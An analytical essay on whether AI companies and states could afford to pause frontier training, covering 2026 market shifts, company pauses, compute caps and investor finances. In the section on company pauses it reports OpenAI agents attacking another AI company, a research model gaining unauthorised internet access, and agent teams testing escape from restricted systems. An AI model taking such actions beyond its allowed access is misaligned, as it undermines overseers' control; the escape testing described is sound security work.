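A technical lead is worth money only if customers switch to the better model, and some switch very quickly. Vercel, which hosts web applications, runs a gateway that gives developers access to models from many suppliers. Within two days of joining the gateway, GPT-6 Astra, which cost twice as much per token as GPT-5.6 Sol, accounted for a third of spending there on OpenAI's models, according to TechCentral.ie's *Open weight models process majority of AI tokens for the first time*.

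Customers also leave expensive models quickly. Anthropic's Fable 5 fell from 13.2% of total spending on the gateway in July to 4.9% in August. But the teams that cut back on it moved to Anthropic's cheaper Opus 5 more than to any other model, and Anthropic still took 64% of all spending that month. A company that paused could likewise keep some customers by offering them a cheaper model it already had.

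OpenRouter, a similar service, has seen spending shift faster between companies. In November, Google received only about a quarter of what OpenRouter's users spent on Google and Anthropic combined. Boursorama's *Google bouscule la domination d'Anthropic dans l'IA* (2026) reports that a month later Google had overtaken Anthropic for the first time in 2026. These customers are probably the easiest to lose, since they have chosen a service that makes switching simple. Boursorama also cites the investment firm Menlo Ventures, which estimates that Anthropic has 55% of large companies' spending on direct access to models and Google has 9%.

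A leading company may keep its customers even when a newcomer overtakes it. In Ramp's data on American businesses, the share paying Anthropic rose from 9% in May 2025 to 34.4% in April 2026, passing OpenAI's 32.3%. OpenAI's share barely fell over that year, according to Tech Times' *Claude Overtakes ChatGPT in U.S. Business AI Payments for the First Time* (2026). But businesses that now pay both companies may have moved most of their spending to Anthropic.

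Anthropic's contracts make it easy for customers to switch to a rival. Most of its revenue comes from usage charges, so a customer can take its business elsewhere by sending fewer requests. Losing a few large customers could do a lot of damage, because the five largest provided about a quarter of its revenue in the first nine months of 2026, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus*.

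A company that stood still would also face pressure from cheaper models. Open-weight models' share of tokens on Vercel's gateway rose from 13% in April to 56% in August. They accounted for only 14% of spending there, so the leading companies have lost a much smaller share of revenue to them than of usage. Chinese models accounted for nearly two thirds of use on OpenRouter in July, according to Journal du Net's *Le tsunami des IA chinoises en graphiques*, which warns that many businesses buy directly from developers and don't appear in the data.

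A company that paused alone for a year might well keep only 30% of its customers on OpenRouter. That figure seems too low for large businesses with long-standing suppliers.

### What happened to the companies that paused

OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed their own training in 2026 without an agreement that others would do the same.

| Company | What stopped | For how long | Why |
|---|---|---|---|
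| OpenAI, summer | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release | Two weeks, with the largest planned run on hold until 28 August | Its agents had attacked another AI company, Hugging Face, and Astra looked dangerously good at hacking |
| OpenAI, September | Training, evaluation and internal use of its most capable models | 11 days, until 1 October | A research model had gained limited access to the internet |
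| Anthropic, November | Pretraining of its next frontier model | At least six weeks, until January or later | To meet a higher safety standard |

OpenAI announced the first pause in August, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026). The company said its new security requirements had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Some of this burden will continue, because the system that now monitors its models adds roughly 20% to the inference compute of the work it covers. A rival that skipped such monitoring could do more research with the same chips.

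OpenAI continued smaller training runs, other research and work on products for customers during the pause, according to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026). OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that the company restarted its large reinforcement learning run on 28 August. It launched Astra on 3 September.

OpenAI then gained on Anthropic. Within weeks, Astra accounted for roughly 13% of business spending on AI in Ramp's data, against about 8% for Anthropic's Fable. OpenRouter's users spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in more than two and a half years, according to Mint's *Anthropic mulls new AI model ahead of IPO*. Before the launch, in July, OpenAI's annualized revenue was over $40 billion and Anthropic's was over $65 billion.

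Mint also cites a Reuters report that Anthropic was considering a new release to keep up with Astra, days after Amodei called on the industry to slow down. Anthropic declined to comment. Its discussions reportedly covered the model's safety too, but the timing suggests that it is hard for a company to ignore a competitor's launch even when its chief executive wants everyone to go slower.

OpenAI's second pause was shorter but stopped more, halting both the training and the evaluation of its most capable models, according to NDTV's *OpenAI Resumes Training AI Models Without Internet After Cyber Incidents*. Before resuming, OpenAI had teams of agents try to escape from its restricted research systems, and they found several unknown flaws for it to fix. *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, in The Tribune, reports that reinforcement learning and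 internal use restarted 11 days after the pause began. Three weeks later, the evaluators METR and Redwood Research reported further weaknesses from a review earlier in the year. OpenAI told them it had repaired those affecting its production safeguards, but they hadn't checked the repairs, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

Anthropic's delay was different because no incident forced it. Amodei announced it on 30 November, about a month after the company's prospectus had mentioned a delayed training run. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that Anthropic was moving more than 100 extra employees to safety and security work, and had found and fixed over 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei called six weeks "substantial" in an industry where leads are so short, and said he would extend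 the delay if safety work hadn't progressed enough by January. Profile.ru's *Anthropic отложит подготовку новой ИИ-модели минимум на шесть недель* reports that smaller-scale work continued, and that Amodei expected it to recover some of the lost ground but by no means all.

Google did not slow down, and it released Gemini 4 Neon on 18 November, in the month when Anthropic had planned to start pretraining. Google said in *Introducing Gemini 4 Neon* that the model ranked third on the testing firm Artificial Analysis's index of overall capability. Neon cost 25% less per token than Claude Opus 5.5. It was Google's fourth Gemini 4 model in about seven weeks and replaced one that Google had introduced on 1 October, according to The Free Press Journal's *Google Launches Gemini 4 Neon Mid-Tier AI Model*.

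Google's gains on OpenRouter must have causes other than Anthropic's pause, such as Neon's quality and price, because a model that began pretraining in November would not have been on sale that month anyway. If Anthropic loses customers because of the delay, it will probably lose them well into 2027, when its next model arrives later than it would have without the pause.

Anthropic's finances were strong before Amodei announced the delay. Its revenue for the third quarter was $16.8 billion, nearly 50% more than in the second, according to The Irish Times' *AI firm Anthropic begins countdown to IPO with prospectus filing* (2026). Investors valued the company at $965 billion in May, and some of its backers expected $2 trillion or more in August. It listed on the stock market on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion. Its shares rose 15.9% on the day of the announcement, so investors evidently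 didn't think the delay would ruin the company.

The fall in Anthropic's valuation from $2 trillion is also weak evidence that caution is expensive. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* reports that some investors cut their valuation of the company to about $1.5 trillion in a single week in October, after Anthropic had shown them financial details and while AI shares were falling worldwide.

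OpenAI's gains after its summer pause don't establish that pausing is harmless either, because we would need to know how the company would have done without it. Astra was a better model than its predecessor, and OpenAI might have gained even more by launching it a few weeks earlier. A two-week pause is also too short to use up a lead of several months, particularly when much of the research continues. Most of the figures are unaudited, and Anthropic gave its backers the third-quarter total before publishing full accounts. Annual run rates extrapolate from a short period, and OpenRouter and Ramp each cover an unrepresentative group of customers.

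A company can evidently survive a short, partial pause. None of these cases shows what would happen if it stopped all frontier training for a year while its rivals released two or three new generations of models.

### Promises that depend on rivals

AI companies' safety rules reflect their fear of falling behind. In 2025, OpenAI revised its framework for handling dangerous models. The new version left open the possibility of releasing a model with "critical" risks if a rival had already released a similar one, according to TechRider.ro's *Manipularea și dezinformarea, eliminate de OpenAI din lista riscurilor critice*. Rodriguez describes the change more broadly, as permission to relax safety requirements when a competitor releases a high-risk system without such requirements.

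In February 2026, Anthropic withdrew its commitment to pause training powerful models if their capabilities outgrew its ability to control them. Anthropic explained in its new policy that the world could end up "less safe" if one developer paused while others trained and deployed models without strong protections, as quoted in Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

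This reasoning works if the company that pauses is more careful than the ones that overtake it. But every company can believe it is the more careful one, and if they all act on that belief, nobody pauses. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei defends Anthropic's place near the front by arguing that its good practices pressure other companies to match them. He admits that being ahead also speeds up the whole field. In a footnote, he adds that a company that isn't in the lead can still have this influence, though less of it. If so, Anthropic could fall to second or third place without losing all of its reason for competing.

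A pause can also hold if each side promises to pause for as long as the other does. Suppose A and B make this promise and face the choice in the table every year. If A breaks the promise, it earns an extra $17 billion in the first year. B then resumes training, and A earns $45 billion a year instead of $48 billion from the second year on. A does better by keeping the promise if it discounts future income by less than about 18% a year (3 ÷ 17), because the $3 billion lost every year then outweighs the one-time gain.

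That result requires B to discover the cheating within a year and then catch up at once. The promise would be worth much less if A could train in secret for two years, or if the first company to resume would stay ahead permanently. Companies that expect AI to start improving itself have good reason to worry about a permanent lead. OpenAI's rule permits a company to lower its standards after a rival does, but it doesn't commit anyone to join a rival in a pause.

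### When the players are states

A government can make every company in its own country stop, so that none falls behind the others. This is why Rodriguez argues for rules that bind every company at once. No higher authority can make every country stop, and a state that falls behind may lose more than sales.

Computer security is an example. In OpenAI's tests, Astra broke into a well-protected browser through flaws that nobody had known about. If a country had only last year's model while its rivals had one like Astra, it might be unable to find the holes in its own software before somebody else used them. Making full use of the older model in its banks and hospitals would not make the country safer, and would leave them more dependent on software that its rivals could attack.

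However, states may also have more reason to stop together. Suppose the next model is dangerous, so that each side's payoff in the table falls by an expected loss of h if either side trains it. If B trains, A still does better by training, because it can't avoid the danger by holding back. But if B pauses, A gets 65 − h from training and 48 from pausing, so it prefers to pause when h is more than 17. Both sides training and both sides pausing are then stable outcomes, and each side's choice depends on what it expects the other to do.

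A company's owners can lose at most what they invested, so they may ignore much of the harm that a catastrophe would do to everyone else. A government that cares about its population has reason to count all the harm within its borders. Two governments that both thought the danger was large could therefore find it easier to pause than two companies would. Each would still need to be confident that the other had really stopped.

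Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He also cites AI's great benefits and his belief that people can build it safely, and says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. But he does want to go slower. His proposals include laws that would block the training of models above certain capability levels unless safety had improved to match, and cooperating with China on safety while continuing to limit chip exports. Those limits could lengthen the American lead and give American companies more time to be careful.

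The AI Futures Project would take the steps in a different order. *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026) calls for a pause in AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that the United States is serious. American negotiators would then try very hard to reach an international agreement. Development would resume only if the talks failed and the Chinese government seemed determined to race regardless, and then as slowly as possible without losing to China.

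Much of the disagreement is about how much time safety requires. Lifland thinks making the risk very small will take many years of slower development, far longer than the American lead, so an agreement with China is probably essential. He reads Amodei as believing that a slowdown within the United States could be enough. If a few extra months were sufficient, the United States could delay by that much and still be ahead.

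Lifland's group also estimates that Anthropic's six-week delay will push back the arrival of dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, because the rest of Anthropic's research continues. Lifland thinks the true figure is slightly higher. This is consistent with Amodei's claim that the delay is substantial, because a company can fall weeks behind its competitors without delaying dangerous AI by nearly as much.

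Anthropic will wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve its successors, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Lifland expects this to delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks if companies keep to it throughout the period of rapid progress. A wait of 60 to 90 days, which Amodei suggests for legislation, would delay it by about two months. No company would fall behind under a law that covered them all, but if Anthropic adopted the longer wait alone, its rivals could use their new models to improve the next ones while Anthropic waited.

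The American and Chinese governments have taken much smaller steps. The White House has moved to set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents, which Amodei welcomes. Its Accord on Super Intelligence encourages American companies to accept outside evaluators like those Anthropic has admitted, and officials have been working on a process for testing models before release. Outside evaluators could help check whether a company had stopped training, and a hotline could help prevent an accident from turning into a confrontation, but neither commits anyone to stop. China's willingness to discuss accidents is not much evidence that it would accept limits on training, which Lifland's plan would test by asking.

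Mowshowitz wants Amodei to say whether he would support a pause that included every relevant party. Amodei's warning about authoritarian states applies mainly to a pause that leaves them out, but his point about AI's benefits applies even if everyone stops. If he would reject a universal pause because of the benefits alone, he should care a great deal about how many of those benefits existing models could supply.

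## Algorithmic progress during a pause

Governments can count chips more easily than they can measure capability, so many pause proposals limit training compute. But developers keep finding ways to get the same capability from less compute. A limit that now keeps new models well below today's frontier may let a developer reach that frontier in a few years.

### How quickly a compute limit weakens

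Suppose the largest training run before the pause took F FLOP, and the government permits nothing above F ÷ R. Better methods divide the compute needed for any given capability by g each year. After t years, a developer can match the old frontier with F ÷ gᵗ FLOP, and the limit allows this once gᵗ reaches R:

t = ln R ÷ ln g

Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that xAI used about 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP to train Grok 4. A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP, the level in one proposed international agreement, is 500 times lower.

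| Yearly gain in efficiency (g) | Years until a run of 10²⁴ FLOP matches Grok 4 | Extra years from a cap ten times lower |
|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 5.7 | 2.1 |
| 6 times | 3.5 | 1.3 |
| 16 times | 2.2 | 0.8 |
| 60 times | 1.5 | 0.6 |

Lowering the cap adds little time, because t depends on the logarithm of R. To keep the best permitted model from improving, a government would have to cut the cap by a factor of g every year. With a sixfold yearly gain, a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would have to fall below 5 × 10²¹ FLOP within three years.

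### What the efficiency estimates measure

The four rates in the table come from published estimates, which differ partly because they measure different things. The threefold rate comes from *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024), a statistical study of hundreds of models from 2012 to 2023 that covers only pretraining. The estimate assumes that all labs have equally good methods at any given date. In Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress*, one of the study's authors concedes that this assumption is clearly false and that the true rate might be up to nine times slower.

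The sixfold rate is more recent. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, put 179 models on a single scale of capability, using their scores on 38 benchmarks. To separate methods from compute, they looked at three families of Meta's Llama models. Within each family, Meta used the same recipe at several sizes, so the differences in capability show what extra compute does by itself. They describe capability C as

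C = k × ln(training FLOP) + b

where k is the benefit of extra compute and b is the quality of the methods. The Llama families gave an average k of 0.168, and b rose by 0.297 a year among frontier models. The yearly gain in efficiency is therefore e^(0.297 ÷ 0.168), or about 6. But there were only four models in each family, and the families disagree. Llama 2 implies a gain of 4 times a year, while Llama 3.1 implies 20.

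If a government set its cap at the existing frontier, R would be 1 and the formula would give zero years. Frontier capability has been rising by about 0.55 points a year on this scale, and better methods alone would still add about 0.3 a year. So freezing training compute would slow progress by a little less than half. Developers would still make an improvement as large as the one from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5 about every two years.

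The highest rates come from *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the risks of advanced AI. For each of a series of capability levels, MIRI's researcher estimated how fast the smallest training run that had reached that level was shrinking. The median across levels was 16-fold a year, and an average using the researcher's own weights was 60-fold. The results for individual levels ranged from about 2-fold to about 30,000-fold a year, so the method is clearly fragile. The researcher's overall guess for the following year was 20-fold, with an 80% range of 2-fold to 200-fold.

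One reader of *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* suspected that the result depended on Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model, which were trained with a lot of compute to make up for poor methods. Without those two models, the average fell to 44× per year and the median stayed at 16×, and the reader withdrew the objection. Other objections remain. Newer models may have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and reasoning models need less training compute partly because they use more compute for each answer. Even so, the reader's own forecast implied a gain of about 13× over the next year.

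Developers who are behind catch up faster partly because they can distill an existing model. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, which kept 97% of its teacher model's capabilities with 3% of the training compute.

During a pause, developers could still learn from the old frontier models, so the catch-up rates are probably the better guide to how soon a permitted run could match Grok 4. They are a poor guide to progress after that, because distillation can't take a model much beyond its teacher. Once permitted models reached the old frontier, their developers would have to rely on the slower kind of progress. A cap could therefore lose most of its effect in two or three years, and the frontier could still move fairly slowly after that.

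In Epoch AI's post, the author's best guess for algorithmic progress, including post-training, is about 10 times a year, with an 80% range of 2 to 50. For R = 500, that gives 2.7 years, with a range of 1.6 to 9. No published estimate covers the closed models of 2026. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) reports that data on training compute have been scarce since 2024. This shortage also makes R uncertain for today's best models, which are well ahead of Grok 4.

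### Would a pause slow the search for better methods?

Researchers measured all these rates while training compute was growing four- or fivefold a year. Some of the progress in methods may depend on that growth, which a pause would stop.

Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025), in *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, removed individual improvements from small language models to see how much each had contributed. Most of the improvements made training less than twice as efficient, and the combined gain was about the same for larger models as for smaller ones. The big exception was the switch from the older LSTM design to the transformer, which nearly all language models now use. In small runs, the transformer needed about an eighth of the LSTM's compute to reach one level of accuracy and about a twenty-ninth to reach a higher level.

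They then extrapolated to the compute budgets of notable 2023 models. At that scale, the transformer was equivalent to using 352 times as much compute. A better balance between model size and the amount of data, which also helps more at larger scales, was equivalent to 3.7 times as much, and everything else they counted to 2.6 times as much. Multiplied together, these gains are equivalent to about 3,360 times as much compute since 2012, or 2.1 times a year. The two changes that depend on scale account for 88% of the total in logarithmic terms.

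If this is right, much of the apparent progress in methods came from two ideas that became more valuable as companies bought more chips. Under a cap, their value would stop growing. On these figures, a developer who adopted the transformer in 2017 and used the 2023 level of compute throughout would have become at most about ten times more efficient through better methods by 2023, or roughly 1.5 times a year. At that rate, developers under a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would take about 16 years to match Grok 4.

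That view is probably too favorable to a cap. A new design as good as the transformer would bring a large gain even at 10²⁴ FLOP, and a pause wouldn't stop people from looking for one. The view also relies on a long extrapolation, since, as Epoch AI points out, the experiments used at most 10¹⁸ FLOP, and fewer than 10¹⁷ for LSTMs. *Algorithmic progress in language models* reached the opposite conclusion, that effects of this kind were negligible. But compute and methods improved together over the years it covers, so historical data can't easily separate their effects.

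Gundlach and colleagues also did no experiments on training data or post-training. Better data may account for much of the measured progress, according to Epoch AI's post, which gives its author's own views. Developers have moved from raw web pages to heavily filtered and partly synthetic text. Capabilities also improved in a recent year though training compute grew little, which better data would explain more easily than scale. A cap on the size of training runs wouldn't stop anyone from improving data.

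Researchers have found many better training methods with little compute. Barnett (2025), in *Compute Requirements for Algorithmic Innovation in Frontier AI Models*, traced 36 pretraining innovations in Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3 back to the papers that introduced them. Half would have been possible either with no more compute than OpenAI used to train GPT-2 in 2019 or with only eight H100 chips. Nine took negligible computation. Researchers invented the transformer using a single machine with eight chips.

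Published papers leave out failed experiments and the later tests of whether an idea works in a large model. Those tests can be decisive. Epoch AI quotes a researcher who helped pretrain GPT-4.5 as saying that many ideas "look good at small scale, but don't look good at large scale". The compute used to develop a typical innovation is also growing, by about 2.5 times a year. On that trend, Barnett expects the median innovation that uses a significant amount of compute to need 10²⁴ FLOP by 2028. That total covers all the experiments in a paper, so a limit of 10²⁴ FLOP on each run would still allow most of them.

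Researchers might also make up for a shortage of experiments by thinking harder about which ones to run. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) looked for evidence of this in the spending of four AI companies between 2014 and 2024. If compute can replace researchers, companies should shift strongly towards compute as it gets cheaper relative to salaries. They estimated the elasticity of substitution, which is above 1 when one input can easily replace the other and near 0 when the company needs both in fixed proportions. A simple model gave 2.58, but a model that assumed experiments have to grow along with the largest models gave −0.10, which is effectively zero. With 27 observations and a lot of guesswork in the data, they couldn't say which model was right.

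The second model measures research capacity by how many near-frontier experiments a company can run. A cap would increase that number by making the largest permitted run much smaller. The chips that could carry out one run of 5 × 10²⁶ FLOP could carry out 500 runs of 10²⁴ FLOP. So if a government limited the size of runs but not the total compute used for research, companies could run many full-scale tests of methods suited to permitted models. They might make fast progress on those methods while learning little about what works in much larger models.

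### Existing models as AI researchers

Unlike most substitutes, existing AI models can help develop the models they substitute for, which are the ones a pause forbids. Leaving them in use reduces the benefits lost during a pause, but it may also shorten the pause.

Existing AI models already do a good deal of research work. Cunningham and colleagues cite a METR survey in which technical workers reported being 1.4 to 2 times as productive with AI, and an Anthropic document that put the figure at about 4 for Claude Mythos Preview. Anthropic's engineers each merged about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. At OpenAI, the share of research compute used to run coding models internally grew 100-fold in the six months to July 2026.

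None of these figures measures research progress directly. People often misjudge how much time AI saves them, and an engineer can merge eight times as much code without learning eight times as much. In the companies' own tests, models generally beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program or training process more efficient, but they still fail at most complex debugging problems.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate whether this help is enough for AI progress to keep accelerating with no growth in researchers or compute. They measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, a version of Ho's combined benchmark scale. A threefold gain in efficiency raises the index by about seven points. On past trends, achieving the next threefold gain as quickly would take about three times as much research effort, because the easier ideas have already been found. Each one-point gain would therefore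 have to make research at least 15% more productive. Their rough estimate is 9%, which compounds to a little under twofold over seven points, short of the threefold increase needed.

If a pause fixed the number of researchers and all the compute they use, progress would gradually slow, though less than it would without AI. The 9% is uncertain and appears to be rising. A pause on frontier training alone would fix neither the number of researchers nor their compute, because companies could hire more people and run AI researchers on the chips freed from training. If AI doubled the pace of research, a threefold yearly gain would become ninefold, and a model trained within the cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would match Grok 4 after 2.8 years instead of 5.7.

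*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models a developer who divides research tasks between people and AI researchers to get the most research done. As AI becomes more efficient, the same chips do more of this work. But the model leaves out the compute needed for training and experiments, so it describes how far AI can replace human thinking, not whether a compute cap would slow the research anyway.

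Research might also speed up in bursts. Suppose training has two parts that use equal amounts of compute, and AI can reduce the compute for only one. Even if AI eliminates that part, training becomes only twice as efficient. Some improvements also have a fixed limit. For example, software that already uses half of a chip's capacity can at most double its speed.

Supporters of a pause can reply that existing models speed up safety research too. Astral Codex Ten notes that researchers learn more about controlling AI when they have advanced models to experiment on. The models can also do some of the research, as OpenAI's agents did when they found previously unknown flaws in the company's restricted systems.

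Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help research most where people can check the results easily. A developer can measure in minutes whether new code runs faster. A security hole is also easy to confirm, because testers can see whether the agent gets out. Showing that a model won't deceive anyone is much harder, so AI may speed up that part of safety research less than the search for cheaper training. If so, a pause would allow less of that safety work before it stopped being effective than if both sped up equally.

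A government could forbid companies to use AI to improve training methods while allowing other uses. This partial ban would do little direct harm to hospitals or law firms, but it would be hard to enforce because the same coding agent can work on both billing systems and training programs. An auditor inside the company might notice prohibited work, especially if it took thousands of chips. A few researchers working with an open-weight model would be much harder to find.

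### What happens when the pause ends

Progress during a pause may also make the end of the pause more dangerous. In Astral Codex Ten's account of the 2023 debate, a pause slows the improvement of methods only slightly and doesn't slow the improvement of chips at all. When the pause ends, every company rushes to use the accumulated improvements, and capability increases in one giant jump. Critics of a pause consider this more dangerous than gradual progress, because gradual progress lets people learn from each generation's faults before they face a much stronger one.

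The amount of training could jump sharply when a pause ends. The total computing power of AI chips has been growing about 3.3-fold a year. If that continued and training methods became three times as efficient each year, a developer could do the equivalent of about 10 times as much training after a one-year pause and about 100 times as much after two years. Without a pause, the world might have reached the same point, but through several generations of models.

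Companies might order fewer chips during a pause if they couldn't train larger models, and the work of Gundlach and colleagues suggests that training methods might also improve more slowly. However, their results also give a reason to worry about the jump in capabilities after the pause. Some ideas help much more in large models, so researchers who can test them only in small ones may not recognise the best. When the pause ended, companies would try many of these ideas at full scale for the first time, and the results might surprise even the developers.

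OpenAI's pretraining improved quickly from GPT-5.3 onwards, after almost three slow years. This looks a bit like an overhang, but it is weak evidence for one, because nobody had forbidden larger runs and post-training had kept improving the company's models during those years.

Heavy use of existing models might reduce the overhang, because chips serving customers aren't idle. Suppose a company has 100 units of compute and uses 66 for research and training, roughly Anthropic's split in early 2026. After a year's pause it has 330 units. If customers use 264 of them, 66 are left for research, the same as before. To return to its old split, the company would have to take back more than half of its customers' compute and lose the revenue from it.

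The company could still train a much larger model without turning customers away. About a tenth of OpenAI's research and development compute in 2024 went to final training runs, according to an estimate that Cunningham and colleagues cite. With a similar split, the company in the example would have spent about 7 of its 66 units on final runs before the pause. After the pause, it could suspend its experiments and spend nearly all 66 on one model, making the run up to about ten times larger. Serving more customers also brings in money for more chips, so widespread use could increase the total compute the company has when the pause ends.

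Raising the limit gradually would probably do more to prevent a jump. Nardo's 2023 speed limit, which let the largest permitted run grow by 58% a year, could do this. With methods improving threefold a year, developers could do the equivalent of nearly five times as much training each year as the year before, compared with 12 to 15 times at the recent pace of scaling. But every company would have chips ready for a far larger run, and each would have to trust that its rivals weren't already using theirs for one.

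## Investment and adoption plans that assume better models

Companies have already ordered many of the chips that would accumulate during a pause, and often can't cancel the orders. Investors funded these orders because they expect AI to earn far more than it does now, partly through better models. Businesses that buy AI may put off building anything around this year's models if they expect much better ones next year. A pause would disrupt investors' plans, but it might persuade some buyers to stop waiting.

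### What investors are counting on

In his interview with Patel, Amodei estimated that the AI industry would build 10 to 15 gigawatts of computing capacity in 2026, and that each gigawatt costs $10 billion to $15 billion a year. At those rates, the new capacity would add $100 billion to $225 billion to the industry's annual costs. Companies have borrowed much of the money. AI-related borrowing passed $500 billion in 2026, according to Világgazdaság's *Fordulóponthoz érkezett a mesterséges intelligencia?* (2026). The largest cloud companies accounted for $279 billion of that, more than two and a half times what they borrowed in all of 2025.

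Anthropic has promised to spend far more than it earns. Tom's Hardware adds up its named computing contracts to roughly $800 billion. The five largest with stated amounts would cost about $103 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, while Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was about $67 billion. Its stock market value on 3 December was about $1.6 trillion, according to *Anthropic Aktie* (2026), an article on a German investment site.

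A rough calculation gives some idea of how much of that value depends on better models. If investors will eventually pay 20 times Anthropic's yearly profit, and 30% of its revenue is profit (both figures are invented), the company would need revenue of about $267 billion a year to be worth $1.6 trillion. That is four times its third-quarter rate. Anthropic's original estimate of what full use of existing models would be worth implies that about nine-tenths of the value is still to come, so fourfold growth is conceivable. The most sceptical estimate implies that existing models have already delivered more than half of their value, so spending on them could hardly double. Someone who thinks the shares are worth this price must therefore be optimistic about existing models, expect better ones, or expect Anthropic to take a lot of business from its rivals.

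Anthropic is planning on better models. Zvi Mowshowitz reads its prospectus as making "closing the loop", or using AI to build better AI, the core of the business plan. He says the company claims it will lose to its rivals if it doesn't manage this.

OpenAI's investors seem to need better models too. In March they valued the company at $852 billion. Late in November its revenue was running at about $50 billion a year, nearly 20% below its target for the quarter. *Anthropic Aktie* reports that the Wall Street Journal attributed the shortfall to a lukewarm reception for GPT-6.2. After the Journal's report, Nvidia's shares fell almost 5% overnight and Nasdaq 100 futures fell more than 2%. Investors had apparently expected the new model to increase revenue. But some of OpenAI's customers may have gone to Anthropic, so the shortfall doesn't prove that total spending on AI stalls without a better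 model.

### What a pause would save

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, has said the company would be profitable if it didn't have to pay for training. That wasn't quite true for 2025 as a whole. *OpenAI Losses Increased Nearly 8X in 2025, With Spending Hitting $34 Billion* (Zitron, 2026) reports on OpenAI's audited accounts, and *OpenAI made $13 billion in 2025 and lost $21 billion doing it* (Jacobs) breaks down the costs. *Anthropic's IPO filing opens the books* (Hindustan Times) reports Anthropic's operating loss.

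| In billions of dollars | OpenAI, 2025 | Anthropic, first half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 13.1 | 16.3 |
| Operating loss | 20.9 | 0.7 |
| Research and development | 19.2 | at least 5.9 (compute only) |
| Result without that research and development | loss of 1.7 | profit of at least 5.2 |

OpenAI would have lost money in 2025 even if it had spent nothing on research and development. It may have come closer to Altman's claim by December, because its monthly revenue was approaching $2 billion, nearly twice the year's average.

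A pause on frontier training would save much less than the table suggests. The research figures include experiments, and OpenAI's presumably include salaries. A company would keep paying for much of this during a pause. One estimate is that a tenth of OpenAI's research compute in 2024 went to final training runs. If the same share applied to Anthropic, its final runs cost about $600 million in the half-year. Saving that amount would not quite have erased Anthropic's operating loss, and the company was making an operating profit by the second quarter anyway.

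Amodei explained the finances to Patel with made-up numbers. A company spends $1 billion to train a model. The next year the model brings in $4 billion and costs $1 billion to run, for a lifetime profit of $2 billion. But that same year the company also spends $10 billion to train a successor, so it loses $7 billion. On these numbers, a company that skipped the successor would make $3 billion that year.

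Patel objected that the profit would last about two months, because customers would leave for a better model. Amodei himself had said that a company that only served its current models would fall behind and lose its customers. Both were describing a company that stops training better models while its competitors continue. If every company stopped, nobody could offer a model beyond the old frontier, but the developers behind it could still catch up. Customers could then choose between several equally good models, and prices would probably fall. That would hurt investors but benefit customers.

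Some commentators think investors would benefit from a slowdown. Mikhailov told PYMNTS that AI companies can make more money by selling what they already have, and that a slowdown might also bring rules that hurt the open-weight and Chinese models undercutting their prices. Világgazdaság argues that Anthropic's delay could make the company more efficient, since most of its compute spending doesn't go toward serving paying customers.

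Anthropic has to pay for most of its chips whether it trains on them or not. In September it expected to spend at least $518 billion on computing over a decade, about 80% of which it either couldn't cancel or would owe regardless of use, according to a Reuters report cited in IBTimes UK's *Anthropic's IPO Filing Reveals AI Computing Commitments Through 2045* (2026). The main exception is a contract with SpaceXAI for about $3.1 billion a month, which Anthropic can end on 90 days' notice from early 2027. The other four large contracts would still cost about $66 billion a year once suppliers deliver everything, almost as much as Anthropic's annual revenue at its third-quarter rate.

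A pause would help Anthropic financially mainly by letting it sell the computing power it now uses for training. Customers currently want more than it can supply. Much more capacity will arrive from 2027, but customers might not want all of it if models have stopped improving.

Amodei told Patel that overestimating demand could bankrupt Anthropic, because companies commit to data centres a year or two before the centres open. If Anthropic ordered $1 trillion a year of computing power expecting $1 trillion in revenue, and earned $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. He said that being wrong by a single year about how fast revenue grows could have the same effect, so Anthropic orders less than its most hopeful forecasts would justify. An unexpected pause could delay revenue by a year at every company at once, including any that left themselves less room for error.

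### How markets have reacted

Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic had publicly traded shares in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slowdown and OpenAI stopped training its most capable models. Investors could react only by trading shares of other companies, such as chipmakers, whose prices could move for many other reasons. Anthropic's delay is a better test of how investors react because the company had gone public 11 days before Amodei announced the delay.

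Anthropic's shares rose about 7% when the market opened that morning, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). They ended the day at $106.45, up from about $92. But they had been recovering since the previous week and had already regained about $18 from their low before the announcement. Anthropic had sold the shares at $83, and they opened at $111.50 on 19 November and touched $73.85 six days later, according to *Anthropic-Aktie vor dem Sprung in den NASDAQ 100* (2026).

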